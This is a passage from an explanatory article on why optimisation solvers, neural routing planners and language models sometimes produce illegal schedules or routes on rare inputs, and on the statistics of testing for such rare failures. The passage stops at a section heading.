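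Modellers do this with a device named big-M, a large constant that switches a constraint on or off. Suppose a warehouse may ship goods only if the company pays to open it. A modeller can write

x ≤ M × y

where x is the quantity shipped and y is 1 if the warehouse is open and 0 if it is closed. When y is 0, x must be 0. When y is 1, x can be anything up to M, so the modeller picks an M larger than any plausible shipment.

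If M is 1,000,000, a value of y just under 0.00001 counts as zero, but it allows x to reach almost 10. The company can ship nearly ten units from a warehouse that the plan lists as closed, without paying to open it. Gurobi calls this a trickle flow.

In this example, the solver would break the rule only when demand was unusually small. A shipment of 500 units needs a y of at least 0.0005, which is outside the tolerance, so the solver has to open the warehouse. A shipment of eight units needs only 0.000008, which is within the tolerance, so the solver can ship them without opening the warehouse. A company that normally ships hundreds of units from each warehouse could use the model for years before a tiny order triggered the violation.

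A similar switch can appear in a rest rule:

rest ≥ 11 − M × (1 − y)

Here y is 1 if the same driver works both shifts and 0 otherwise, so the rule applies only in the first case. If the program measures rest in hours and M is 1,000,000, a y of 0.99999 counts as 1 but reduces the required rest from 11 hours to one. In a one-week roster, M never needs to exceed 168, the number of hours in a week, and the same tolerance would then reduce the required rest by only about six seconds. On days when every driver has had 16 hours off, both values of M produce legal rosters.

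The size of M therefore matters more than the existence of a tolerance. Gurobi recommends using the smallest M that the problem allows. It also offers constraints that express the on-off condition directly, which may be more accurate but often take longer to solve. A tighter tolerance also helps, but it often slows the solver significantly and has limited success. Some rest rules avoid the problem. For example, the ban on a night shift followed by a morning shift uses no large constant, and a tolerance of a millionth is too small to allow the second shift.

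Small errors can also pass from one planning step to the next. In *Binary variables which are not zero*, a post on Gurobi's support forum, Henrik described a planner that used each solution to set up the next problem. The solver returned about 0.000002 instead of zero for one binary variable. His program rounded this to zero in one place but multiplied the unrounded value by 13,000 in another, which gave about 0.026. The two results were inconsistent, so the next problem had no solution. A much tighter tolerance fixed this, but he asked for a remedy that would not slow the solver down.

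Tolerances matter most when a problem only just has a legal plan, or only just lacks one. Gurobi warns that a solver can legitimately report such a model as feasible under one setting and infeasible under another. The choice of units can have a similar effect. Gurobi randomly rescaled the variables in a test problem with 975 constraints, which in exact arithmetic changes only the units. With factors up to 1,000, the solver found the same best score as before. With factors up to ten million, it found that score again but warned of a large constraint violation. At 100 million, it reported that the problem was infeasible or unbounded. Gurobi does not consider this result a bug, and the factors are far more extreme than a switch from minutes to hours.

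### Rules that seldom apply

A programmer can also encode a rule correctly for ordinary days but wrongly for rare ones, such as when the clocks change. A driver who finishes at 20:00 on Saturday and starts at 07:00 on Sunday appears to have 11 hours of rest, but gets only 10 if the clocks go forward that night. A program that subtracts local times will overstate rest by an hour on that one night a year, which breaks the rule only for drivers with less than an hour of slack. The six drivers at the depot who go home at 15:00 would still have 15 hours, so an ordinary roster would not reveal the mistake.

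Split duties cause a different kind of error. A bus driver may work from 06:00 to 10:00, go home, and return from 15:00 to 19:00. The overnight rest starts at 19:00, but if the program records only the end of the first part, it will credit the driver with nine extra hours of rest. A depot that uses split duties every day would probably notice the error, but one that uses them only for a week of railway closures might not.

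Legal exceptions are harder because they change the rule itself, often during a disruption. One example is IndiGo's exemption from the night-duty restrictions, which lasted until 10 February 2026. To apply it correctly, a planner would have to relax those restrictions for one airline and leave the other duty limits alone. It would also have to test the date of each duty, not the date it made the roster, because a roster for the whole of February would fall partly under each version of the rule. A programmer in a hurry might turn off the night-duty check and plan to restore it later. Code for an exception like this gets no trial in ordinary operation and is first used when schedulers are under the most pressure.

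Even a careful programmer may lack a complete rule to implement. The Carmen Systems article says that a full specification of an airline's planning problem usually does not exist and would need repeated revision if it did. It describes Scandinavian Airlines (SAS), which had bases in three countries with their own regulations and staff in several unions with different agreements. From 2002, SAS used a single set of coded rules for all its crew systems. INFORMS reports that the airline could then implement a changed rule in hours or days instead of weeks or months. Carmen sold the software, so its account of the benefits deserves some caution. A shared rule set prevents two programs from applying different versions of a rule, but a coding error in it affects every program at once.

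The article also shows why small encoding errors can become more important as planners improve. It estimates that a 1% difference in solution quality can be worth $30 million a year to a major airline, and says that buyers compare vendors on this difference. An optimiser can find a cheaper schedule by using up slack. If every crew has two hours more rest than it needs, a one-hour error in the program is harmless, but if the optimiser cuts that margin to ten minutes, the same error produces illegal duties.

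### Faults in the solver

A solver can return a wrong answer even when the model is correct. Solvers for mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers, are very large programs. The open-source solver SCIP grew from about 704,000 lines of code to more than a million in ten years. Its bugs have included reporting that a solvable problem has no solution and returning "optimal" solutions that break constraints.

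*MIP-DD* (Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner, 2024) presents a tool that makes such faults easier to locate. It starts with a problem on which the solver fails and a reference solution known to be legal. It then simplifies the problem, for instance by deleting constraints, fixing variables at their reference values or rounding numbers, and runs the solver again. It keeps the change if the fault remains and undoes it otherwise. To save time, it can test many changes together, for example by deleting 1,000 of 100,000 constraints at once. Every change must leave the reference solution legal, so a report that no solution exists remains provably wrong.

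Early versions of the tool contributed to 24 of the 51 documented fixes for mixed-integer problems in SCIP versions 8.0.1 to 8.1.1. One fault had been in the backlog for more than three years. It was in a routine that simplifies problems before the main search, partly by calculating the largest value that part of a constraint can take. An indexing error made the routine use the first variable's limits for every variable, so it got 153,600 instead of 313,600. SCIP solved the user's problem incorrectly under the "aggressive" simplification settings and correctly under the default ones.

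Another fault resembles the big-M problem. The tool reduced a model with 653 variables and 745 constraints to four of each in about four seconds. After SCIP's own simplifications, the small model contained the rule

−20,000,007 × x ≤ −1.198

where x had to be 0 or 1. Only x = 1 satisfies this. SCIP divided both sides by −20,000,007, which turned the rule into "x must be at least 0.00000006". That number was smaller than the solver's tolerance, so SCIP treated it as zero and deleted the rule as redundant. It was then free to choose x = 0 and return an illegal solution. In a related case, the simplification library PaPILO rounded a tiny negative number down to −1 and concluded that a problem had no solution, although one existed within the tolerance.

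A fourth fault produced a solution that satisfied the constraints but was not optimal. SCIP reported an objective value of 23,706 as optimal when the true minimum was 11,460. The fault occurred because one routine passed another a kind of point that the second was not designed to handle. Neither routine was on by default.

These cases support the idea that faults need rare conditions, but not necessarily unusual demand. The triggers were particular settings and awkward numbers, which could occur when demand is ordinary. The 24 fixes do not measure how often SCIP fails in use. MIP-DD needs a failing problem to start from, so someone must first notice that the solver's answer is wrong.

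### What an exact solver guarantees

Exact solvers can prevent much of this. If every rule is a hard constraint and the model is correct, an exact solver either returns a legal plan or reports that none exists. If it reaches a time limit first, any plan it returns is still legal. At the depot, such a solver would not fill shifts with tired drivers, however much the manager raised the penalty for leaving a shift uncovered.

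The guarantee applies only to the model, though, and the model is hard to get right. It has to include the shifts on both sides of each boundary, the rare versions of each rule, and accurate records of who worked when. The solver must also be free of faults, and its tolerances must be small compared with the quantities in the rules. Finally, the organisation has to accept that the solver will sometimes return no plan. Suita's second stage and ERCOT's penalties exist because staff still need a plan when the normal rules cannot all be met.

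Better software can weaken some of these assumptions. Hoen and colleagues describe a version of SCIP that calculates with exact fractions, which removes rounding errors. They also plan to connect MIP-DD to VIPR, a separate program that checks certificates, which record the steps a solver took to reach its conclusion. With a valid certificate, a user need not trust the million lines of code behind the answer. But the certificate covers only the constraints in the model. If a programmer at the depot had typed 8 instead of 11 for the minimum rest, the solver could schedule two drivers with only eight hours of rest, and the certificate for that roster would still be valid.

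## Why do learned planners break rules on unfamiliar inputs?

Unlike a conventional optimiser, whose rules are written as constraints (sometimes incorrectly), a learned planner may have no written rules, only patterns that produced legal plans on its training problems. The best evidence on when those patterns fail comes from vehicle routing, because researchers can generate millions of delivery problems and check every plan by computer.

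### Building a route one stop at a time

A neural routing planner takes in each customer's location, along with details such as order size or permitted delivery times. *Rethinking Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Vehicle Routing Problems* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. The network's encoder converts each customer into a list of numbers. Its decoder uses those numbers to give every unvisited customer a probability, then picks one and adds it to the route. The decoder repeats this until no customers are left, without changing earlier choices.

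Developers train the network with either supervised learning or reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, it learns to copy a conventional solver's plans. In reinforcement learning, it makes several plans for the same problem, and the training program raises the probability of the choices in the better-scoring plans and lowers it for the others.

To keep plans within the rules, designers can block forbidden moves while the planner builds a plan (masking), score the planner lower for violations during training (penalties), or train a network to repair finished plans (refinement).

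### Masking and dead ends

Masking sets the probability of a forbidden move to zero. If a van has room for four more parcels, the planner cannot pick a customer who ordered five. This works well for capacity because the van can always return to the depot and start another trip, so no earlier choice can make the remaining deliveries impossible.

Delivery times are harder because a stop that breaks no rule can make a later delivery late. Suppose a van leaves the depot at 9:00 and has to reach a bakery and a café by 10:00 and a bookshop by 12:00. The bookshop is 20 minutes from the depot and 30 minutes from each of the other two. The bakery is 20 minutes from both the depot and the café. If the van goes to the bookshop first, it arrives on time at 9:20. It can then reach either the bakery or the café at 9:50, but it gets to the other one at 10:10, which is too late. The van can meet every deadline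 by going to the bakery first, then the café, then the bookshop.

A mask that checks only the next arrival time would allow the mistake. So would one that also checks whether the van could then reach each remaining customer in time, because it could reach either one but not both. To block every such mistake, the mask must check before each move whether any legal order of the remaining stops exists. Ten remaining stops can be put in about 3.6 million orders. A clever search doesn't have to try them all, but the check is NP-hard for a single vehicle with time windows (Bi, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems*), so the mask would have to solve a problem about as hard as the one the planner was built to avoid.

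Limiting the number of vehicles can cause dead ends too, because the planner can no longer add a trip when it gets stuck. *UCPO* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested POMO, a widely used routing network from 2020, on problems with 50 customers, time windows and limited capacity. POMO failed to find a legal plan for 0.20% of the problems without a fleet limit and 0.98% of those with one.

A minimum rest period is fairly easy to mask. If a learned planner at the bus depot fills shifts in order of time, it can hide every driver who finished less than 11 hours before the shift starts. On the morning with eight early shifts, the mask would hide all the remaining drivers after the sixth choice, so the planner would leave two shifts uncovered or stop. It would not assign a driver who had rested too little, provided the mask used the correct minimum rest period and accurate finishing times. Limits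 on monthly hours are more like the bookshop example. A planner could use up its most flexible drivers in the first three weeks without breaking any rule, and then have no legal way to cover the fourth week.

### Penalties in training

When designers cannot compute an exact mask, they often add violations to the cost that the network learns to reduce. For time windows, Bi and colleagues use, in effect,

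cost = length of the route + total lateness + number of late stops

A conventional optimiser calculates penalties every time it makes a plan, whereas a learned planner receives them only during training. In use, the learned planner applies what it learned in training, and the program never calculates whether a plan is late unless someone adds a separate check.

Training also reduces an average. Karalias, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Algorithms for Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints*, who have a way to round a network's output to a legal solution for some kinds of constraint, describe the standard procedure. The program calculates the loss (the quantity that training reduces) for each problem, then averages it over a batch or the whole training set. If a share p of the problems are rare ones,

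average loss = (1 − p) × average on ordinary problems + p × average on rare problems

Suppose a learned planner for the depot produces plans that cost 1,000 on an ordinary day. On one training day in 10,000, it needlessly breaks the rest rule twice, at a penalty of 1,500 each time. Those two breaches add only 0.3 to the average. A network that saves 0.4 on every ordinary day but breaks the rule on the rare one would therefore have a lower average loss than one that always obeys it. A larger penalty would help, but Fang and colleagues point out that penalty weights are very sensitive. If the designer sets them badly, the plans come out illegal or needlessly expensive.

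Rare problems also appear in few training updates. Bi and colleagues trained their planner on 100 million generated problems in batches of 128, or about 780,000 updates. A kind of problem that makes up one in a million would appear in about 100 of those updates, each time alongside 127 others. A real depot has far fewer examples. Ten years of daily records cover about 3,650 days, so a combination that occurs once in 20 years will probably be missing, in which case it has no influence on the network.

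Even a large penalty has no effect on training if the network never incurs it. On the depot's ordinary days, the best plan uses the six drivers who went home at 15:00. A network could learn to pick drivers with enough rest, drivers who finished at 15:00, or the six names that usually appear on the early roster. All three produce the same legal plans in training, but only the first is still safe when the depot changes its shift times.

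### Ranking plans instead of weighing penalties

Fang and colleagues try to reduce the dependence on penalty weights. Their method, UCPO, generates many plans for the same problem and ranks every legal plan above every illegal one. It ranks legal plans by cost and illegal plans by the sum of cost and penalties, with lower values ranking higher. Training then makes the top plan more likely relative to the others.

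Fang and colleagues tested the ranking on 10,000 problems in which one vehicle visits 100 stops within tight time windows. PIP, a planner that combines penalties with a one-step look-ahead mask, found no legal plan for 16.27% of them. A short period of extra training with the ranking reduced this to 5.01%. POMO failed on every problem, and extra training did not help. When they trained POMO from scratch with the ranking, it failed on 0.87%.

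A network that produces only illegal plans has no good example to learn from. In another test, Fang and colleagues removed the part of the method that compares illegal plans with each other and trained from scratch on 50-stop problems. The resulting network solved none of them.

A planner that released its first attempt would break the rules more often than these figures suggest, because Fang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one sampled plan was legal. For problems with 100 stops, they drew 100 samples for each of eight versions of the problem. They also report that the choice of penalty weight no longer matters much, since halving or doubling it changed failure rates by at most about half a percentage point. For one planner, though, that change roughly tripled the failure rate, from 0.24% to 0.76%. They attribute such differences to chance in training, which may be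 right, but an operator worried about rare failures would still want to know that the rate could triple.

### A change of vehicle capacity

Luo and colleagues tested nine neural planners trained on deliveries to 100 customers with a vehicle capacity of 50. The average order was 5 units, so a vehicle could serve about ten customers per trip. The researchers generated 10,000 problems at each of seven capacities from 10 to 500 and compared the planners' routes with those of HGS, a strong conventional heuristic.

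At capacity 50, POMO's routes were 3.66% longer than the HGS routes. The gap rose to 20.26% at capacity 10 and 34.12% at capacity 500. For BQ, a more recent network, the gap was 3.25% at capacity 50, 18.02% at 10 and 8.16% at 500. Another network, LEHD, did slightly better at capacity 200 than at 50, so unfamiliar capacities did not always hurt performance.

These percentages measure plan quality, not how often the plans broke a rule. Planners of this kind mask any choice that would exceed a vehicle's capacity, so they don't overload vehicles even on unfamiliar problems. An average gap also doesn't show how bad the worst of the 10,000 cases was. Researchers working on power-grid models have searched for worst cases directly.

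Luo and colleagues attribute the decline to a change in the shape of good routes. With a capacity of 10, a vehicle serves about two customers and returns, so the length of each route depends mostly on the trips to and from the depot. With a capacity of 500, one vehicle can serve nearly everyone in a single long tour. They tested this explanation with networks trained for other problems. At capacity 500, a version of POMO trained for single tours without any capacity limit had a gap of only 2.5%, and a version trained at capacity 10 for vehicles that need not return to the depot had a gap of 1.9%. A network of this type can therefore handle these problems, but POMO kept applying what it had learned from trips with about ten stops.

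The same kind of mistake can make a plan illegal when no mask enforces the rule. Bi and colleagues tested PIP on 100-stop problems with tight time windows. When they trained it on equally tight windows, it found no legal plan for 4.62% of the problems. When they trained it on windows about twice as wide, it found none for 31.37% of the same problems.

### Repairing a finished plan

Refinement changes a complete plan a little at a time, for instance by moving a customer to a different place in the route. Bi and colleagues' planner, Construct-and-Refine, has a shared encoder and two decoders, one trained to build plans and the other to repair them. Training rewards the building decoder for variety as well as quality, so the repairs start from different plans. If a repair improves a plan, the building decoder is trained to copy the result.

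The table gives the share of problems for which each planner found no legal plan. In each problem, one vehicle had to visit 50 or 100 stops within time windows, and at least one legal plan existed. The windows for 100 stops were looser than in Fang and colleagues' tests, so the rates from the two studies are not directly comparable.

| Planner | No legal plan, 50 stops | No legal plan, 100 stops |
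|---|---|---|
| POMO, trained without penalties | 100% | 100% |
| POMO, trained with penalties | 37.27% | 38.22% |
| PIP, one attempt per version of the problem | 2.67% | 6.96% |
| NeuOpt, a repair network, 5,000 steps | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| UDC, which divides the problem into parts | 100% | 100% |
| NCS, which combines building and repair | 100% | 100% |
| Construct-and-Refine with PIP, 20 repair steps | 0.00% | 0.02% |
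| LKH-3, a conventional heuristic, 100 trials | 11.88% | 31.05% |
| LKH-3, 10,000 trials | 0.12% | 0.13% |

Construct-and-Refine did very well on problems like those it had trained on. On problems with 100 stops, it failed on two in 10,000 and took 2.4 minutes for the whole set. NeuOpt also failed on two but took half an hour.

Solvers that aren't neural networks can also produce illegal plans. With few trials, LKH-3 ran out of attempts before finding a legal route, as any heuristic can, but with a hundred times as many it nearly always succeeded. More computing time helps only if the search can reach a legal plan. UDC spent almost five hours on the 100-stop problems and found no legal plan for any of them.

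The complete failure of UDC and NCS should be interpreted with some caution, because they were designed for other routing problems and Bi and colleagues adapted them to this one while promoting a competing method. But a separate experiment suggests that combining two networks is not enough. When Bi and colleagues added a separately trained repair network to a trained copy of PIP, the failure rate with 50 stops fell only from 2.67% to 2.59%. The same repair network found no legal plan when it started from random routes. The failure rate fell to 0.00% only when they trained both parts together.

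Bi and colleagues also tested multi-vehicle delivery problems that combine capacity, time windows, a maximum route length and customers who return goods. A planner can compute an exact mask for these problems, but the mask hides more than 60% of the customers while the planner builds a route. POMO trained with this mask produced routes for 100 customers that were 7.0% longer than those of OR-Tools, a conventional solver. When they replaced the mask with penalties in training, the routes were 1.6% shorter. A company that wants short routes therefore has a reason to train without strict masks.

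Construct-and-Refine restores the mask at the end. On 1,000 of these problems with 50 customers, 2.6% of its first plans were illegal, and learned repair reduced this to 1.1%. The program then rebuilt the routes with the mask on, which guarantees legal plans. This removed the remaining violations but made the routes about 0.2% longer on average. No quick exact mask exists for a single vehicle with time windows, so a few illegal plans remained in the table.

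### Language models as planners

A manager could also describe the staff, shifts and rules to a language model and ask for a roster. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested how often this produces a legal schedule by giving thirteen language models 1,132 scheduling problems in plain English, including factory jobs, project planning, university timetables and nurse rosters. Each model had to write the complete schedule without a solver or other tools, and a program then checked every hard constraint.

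The best model, GPT-5.5, produced a legal schedule for 55.9% of the problems, and the average across all thirteen models was 15.2%. The nurse rosters came from two collections. On 69 problems from a rostering competition, the results depended heavily on difficulty.

| Difficulty | Problems | Legal rosters, GPT-5.5 | Legal rosters, average of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 33 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
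| Medium | 18 | 66.7% | 62.4% |
| Hard | 18 | 0.0% | 1.7% |

On the hard problems in the other nurse collection, however, GPT-5.5 produced legal rosters 88.5% of the time. Oddly, nine of the thirteen models, strong and weak alike, solved exactly 12 of the 18 medium competition problems. The other six problems may share a feature that makes them too hard for nearly every model, or the checking program may treat them differently. Sharma and Sharma do not report rest rules separately, so we cannot tell from their figures how often a model would give a nurse too little rest.

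An ordinary scheduling problem can be unfamiliar to a language model because of how it is written. Sharma and Sharma rewrote 470 problems, changing the order of the rules, the setting and the phrasing but not the underlying problem, and GPT-5.5's share of legal schedules fell from 84.0% to 61.5%. When they changed only the order of the rules, five of the thirteen models, not including GPT-5.5, broke noticeably more or fewer constraints on individual problems than random variation would explain. Reordering the constraints may slow a conventional solver, but it doesn't change which plans are legal.

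These results apply to models released up to April 2026, run mostly on default settings. Sharma and Sharma note that longer reasoning might make the models more consistent. A company could have the language model write the constraints and leave the scheduling to a solver, which Sharma and Sharma tried only briefly. That would avoid errors in the search for a schedule, but the model could still misread the rules.

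### Training on wider inputs

An obvious remedy is to train on a wider range of problems. Luo and colleagues tested this by training a version of LEHD on a million delivery problems, with capacities drawn evenly from 10 to 500, and comparing it with a version trained only at capacity 50. They also tried adding three specialised sub-networks, each for a different range of capacities. The table shows how much longer each model's routes were than those of HGS.

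| Training | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity 50 only | 45.64% | 3.72% | 4.21% | 3.62% | 5.61% | 5.36% | 7.29% |
| Capacities 10 to 500 | 1.88% | 4.51% | 4.69% | 2.25% | 1.28% | 1.03% | 1.25% |
| Capacities 10 to 500, with sub-networks | 1.54% | 3.82% | 3.67% | 1.49% | 0.87% | 0.75% | 0.87% |

The improvement at capacity 10 is very large, and the sub-networks recovered most of the small loss at capacity 50. Training on a wider range of instances also helped POMO with time windows. Its gap fell from 27.34% to 12.40% when windows were two and a half times the normal width, but rose from 11.39% to 12.37% at the normal width. A company whose time windows are usually normal would therefore get slightly worse routes on most days.

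Drawing capacities evenly matters as much as widening their range. A capacity of 10 might be very rare in a company's records, but in this training set it was as common as any other value. Drawing them evenly therefore directly addresses the weakness of average loss, at least for the quantity the developers chose to vary.

However, all seven test capacities lie inside the training range, so the experiment cannot show what happens at capacity 5 or 1,000. Luo and colleagues also kept the number of customers at 100 and drew order sizes from the same range. A depot might train its planner on four to ten early shifts without ever combining ten shifts with four absences and a late finish the night before. Six such quantities with ten levels each give a million combinations, so somebody has to decide in advance which quantities to vary.

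Better methods fail less often on inputs outside their training range, but they still fail. Bi and colleagues trained Construct-and-Refine on the looser time windows and tested it on the tight ones. It failed on 3.52% of problems, a lower rate than PIP's even when PIP was trained on tight windows. But Construct-and-Refine had failed on only 0.02% of problems with the looser windows, so its failure rate rose more than 150-fold.

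They also took planners trained on 100-customer problems with several vehicles and mixed constraints and tested them on the same kind of problem with 200 customers. NeuOpt, which had no final mask, found no legal plan for 75.78% of the larger problems, compared with 39% to 51% at the size it had trained on. Construct-and-Refine, with its masked rebuild, released no illegal plans at either size. Its routes were 2.4% shorter than those of OR-Tools with 100 customers and 2.1% longer with 200.

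## What does a passed test suite say about rare failures?

Before the bus depot adopts a new planner, the manager might test it on last year's records. A tester enters each day's staff, shifts and absences, and a program checks whether the resulting roster is legal. Suppose all 365 rosters pass. We can judge the value of that result most easily by imagining a planner whose failure rate we already know.

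In this example, one day in 200 is unusual. The planner never fails on ordinary days, but it fails on 20% of the unusual ones. Its daily failure rate is therefore

1/200 × 0.2 = 0.001

or one failure every 2.7 years on average. If the days are independent of one another, the chance of 365 days without a failure is 0.999 to the power of 365, or about 69%. About one year in six contains no unusual day at all. Most other years contain only one to three, and the planner usually gets through them.

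The clean year gives the manager only weak evidence that the planner doesn't have this fault. If she put the chance of the fault at 50% beforehand, she should still put it at 41% afterwards.

### The rule of three

To be more certain, the manager could ask how many clean days it would take before a planner this bad would almost certainly have failed. If "almost certainly" means 95% of the time, she needs the number of days n for which

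(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

where p is the daily failure rate. Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The top of the fraction is very close to −3, and for small p the bottom is very close to −p, so n is about 3/p. A rate of 0.001 therefore requires about 3,000 clean days, or just over eight years.

According to the statistical rule of three, after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. If a planner runs once a day for a year without a failure, the limit is 3/365, so it could still have a failure rate of about three times a year. "95% confidence" means that a planner with a failure rate at or above the limit would have had at least a 95% chance of failing during the test. It does not mean that this particular planner has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

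A good planner can easily fail such a test. One with a failure rate of 0.0005, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 days. To pass nine times out of ten, a planner would need a true rate of about a thirtieth of the limit. The manager could decide in advance to tolerate one failure, but she would then need about 4,740 days for the same confidence.

*Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026) compares two programs that set the output of power stations hour by hour. On 100 test problems, the program that considered only the current hour produced a legal result 80% of the time, and the one that looked four hours ahead did so every time. A hundred problems are plenty to show that the second program is more reliable, but by the same rule, it could still fail on up to 3% of such problems. A program that failed on 1% would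 pass all 100 about 37% of the time. Both programs worked from an exact solver's schedules, so the 3% limit may not hold for schedules from a learned planner.

### Rates too low to measure

For some software, 3,000 trials would be far too few. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered programs that control aircraft and nuclear plants. A typical requirement is a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. At that rate, testers running one copy of the program would wait an average of more than 1.1 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

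Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to predict a program's failure rate from the bugs already fixed. The program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to about 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The depot is in a better position because its planner makes only one roster a day. Butler and Finelli calculate that for a system with one input a day and a test that takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure shrinks from 1.1 million years to 1.32 years. They treat such systems as outside their subject, and warn that slow systems usually take longer to run and that testers have to check every answer. Even so, if each run took 177 seconds, as the Suita planner did for its whole roster, 3,000 runs would take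 about six days on one computer, so a shortage of realistic days to test, rather than of computing time, limits the depot.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They ask how likely the program is to keep working, given what the observer believed before the test. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of a further period t without failure, after a clean period t₀, is

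t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a year without failures, there is therefore an even chance of another such year and a 9% chance of ten more. An observer with good reasons to trust the program can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons. In one of the paper's examples, the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, so the observer essentially has to believe that the program meets the requirement before the test begins.

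Running two planners may not solve the problem, because their failures may not be independent. If they were independent and each planner failed on one day in 1,000, both would fail on the same day only once in a million days, or about 2,700 years. Both papers reject the assumption of independence for software. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for every version. The depot's unusual days are an example. If each planner fails on 20% of them, and the planners are otherwise independent, both fail on 4% of unusual days. That is one in 5,000 of all days, or about once in 14 years.

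Eighteen years later, in the short retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt then concerns the equipment that runs the test and the test oracle, which is the means of deciding whether the output is right. If the depot's checking program has the same error as the planner, with 8 hours typed in place of 11, then 3,000 clean days are no evidence about the real rule. If the checking program detects only half of all violations, the depot needs 6,000 clean days instead of 3,000. Littlewood and Strigini also object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, beyond which nobody can demonstrate reliability. They argue that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its owners have the resources to collect.

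### Replaying old records

Unusual days tend to come together, because a storm, a flu outbreak or a railway closure lasts several days, but the calculation so far has treated each day as an independent trial. Suppose unusual days come in spells of five, and the planner fails either on every day of a spell or on none. One day in 200 is still unusual and the daily failure rate is still 0.001, but a spell begins only once in 1,000 days, and a spell with failures only once in 5,000. The chance of 3,000 days without a failure rises from 5% to about 55%, and for 95% confidence the depot would need 15,000 days, or 41 years, of records.

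Old records may also leave out the demand that caused the trouble. Suppose the depot needed eight early buses on the morning of the railway closure but ran only six. If its records list only the shifts that drivers worked, the planner will have to schedule only six buses in the replay, and the hardest morning of the year will be tested as if it were an ordinary one.

Staff corrections are a subtler problem. A tester who checks the rosters that drivers actually worked will miss any breach that a supervisor fixed the evening before. Running the planner again avoids this, but the records still supply each day's starting position, including the time each driver last finished, and those times come from the corrected rosters. In live use, a bad roster on Monday could leave too few rested drivers for Tuesday, but the replay won't show this because it starts Tuesday from the position left by the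 corrected roster.

The software also changes, and an attempted repair can introduce a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to become confident that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time without a failure. A depot that updates its planner every three months never has more than about 90 days of live experience with any version. If none of those days has a failure, the rule of three still only bounds the daily failure rate at about 3%. The depot can replay old records on each new version, but if the developers have already repaired every failure those records exposed, the new version will pass partly because they fitted it to those days. A planner trained on the same records has a similar advantage.

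Littlewood and Strigini add that a test predicts reliability only if its cases are statistically representative of real use, and that no known method converts a result from one environment to another. If a depot has taken over a second town's routes since the test, its planners can't assume that cases drawn from the old days represent the new ones.

### Drawing unusual days more often

A simulator, meaning here a program that invents days of demand and staffing, can supply as many days as the tester wants. If it draws unusual days at their natural frequency, though, most runs are wasted. In the depot example, 1,000 simulated days would contain about five unusual days and one failure. The relative error of the estimated failure rate (its typical error divided by the true rate) is the square root of

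(1 − p) / (pN)

where N is the number of runs. With p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, this is about 100%. The tester might easily see no failures, or two or three.

Importance sampling draws the unusual days more often and then corrects for having done so. Each simulated day x gets a weight

w(x) = natural probability of x / probability with which the tester draws x

and the estimated failure rate is

(1/N) × the sum of w(x) over all the runs that failed.

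Suppose the tester draws unusual days half the time instead of one time in 200. Each unusual day then has a weight of 0.005/0.5, or 0.01. Of 1,000 runs, about 500 are unusual and about 100 of those fail, so the estimate is 100 × 0.01 / 1,000 = 0.001, which is correct. Because the estimate comes from about 100 failures instead of one, its relative error is about 10%. Plain sampling would need roughly 111,000 runs to reach the same error.

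The method gives the right answer on average only if the tester has some chance of drawing every kind of day on which the planner can fail (*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, 2025). Programs that choose the sampling automatically can break this condition. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a test problem with three separate regions of failure, one of which is easy to miss. A method that missed it gave a clearly biased failure probability. A common precaution is a defensive mixture, which takes some of the draws at their natural frequency so that no weight can become very large. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses one to certify limits on rare failure probabilities. The depot's half-and-half scheme has much the same effect, since no day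 can have a weight above 1.99, the weight of an ordinary day.

The 10% figure also depends on ordinary days being safe. We know they are in the example, but a real tester would know only that about 500 ordinary runs had passed. By the rule of three, the planner could still fail on up to 0.6% of ordinary days. Nearly every day is ordinary, so this could add almost 0.006 to the daily failure rate, six times the estimate. If 100,000 ordinary runs had passed, the possible addition would fall to 0.00003, but the tester could have used plain sampling for the same amount of work.

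Importance sampling therefore saves effort mainly when the tester has another reason to trust the system on ordinary days. At this depot she may have one, because picking whoever has been off longest keeps tired drivers off the early shifts on those days. She would rarely have a similar reason to trust a learned planner.

The tester also has to know which days to draw more often. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict which starting positions were likely to lead to failure. They tested programs that had learned to drive a simulated car or keep a simulated human body standing. One standing program fell about once in 110,000 attempts, too rarely for a network to learn from its falls, so the researchers trained the predictor on earlier versions of the program, which fell more often. They then drew each starting position in proportion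 to its natural probability multiplied by the square root of its predicted chance of failure, and reweighted the results. Reliable estimates for the standing programs had previously required more resources than the training itself, but this method made them practical.

A poor predictor makes the estimate less efficient but does not bias it, as long as the predictions stay above a positive minimum. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that the early versions must fail in ways related to the final version's failures. At the depot, for example, a planner's early mistakes might all involve too many shifts, while the finished version fails only when two drivers call in sick.

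### Splitting

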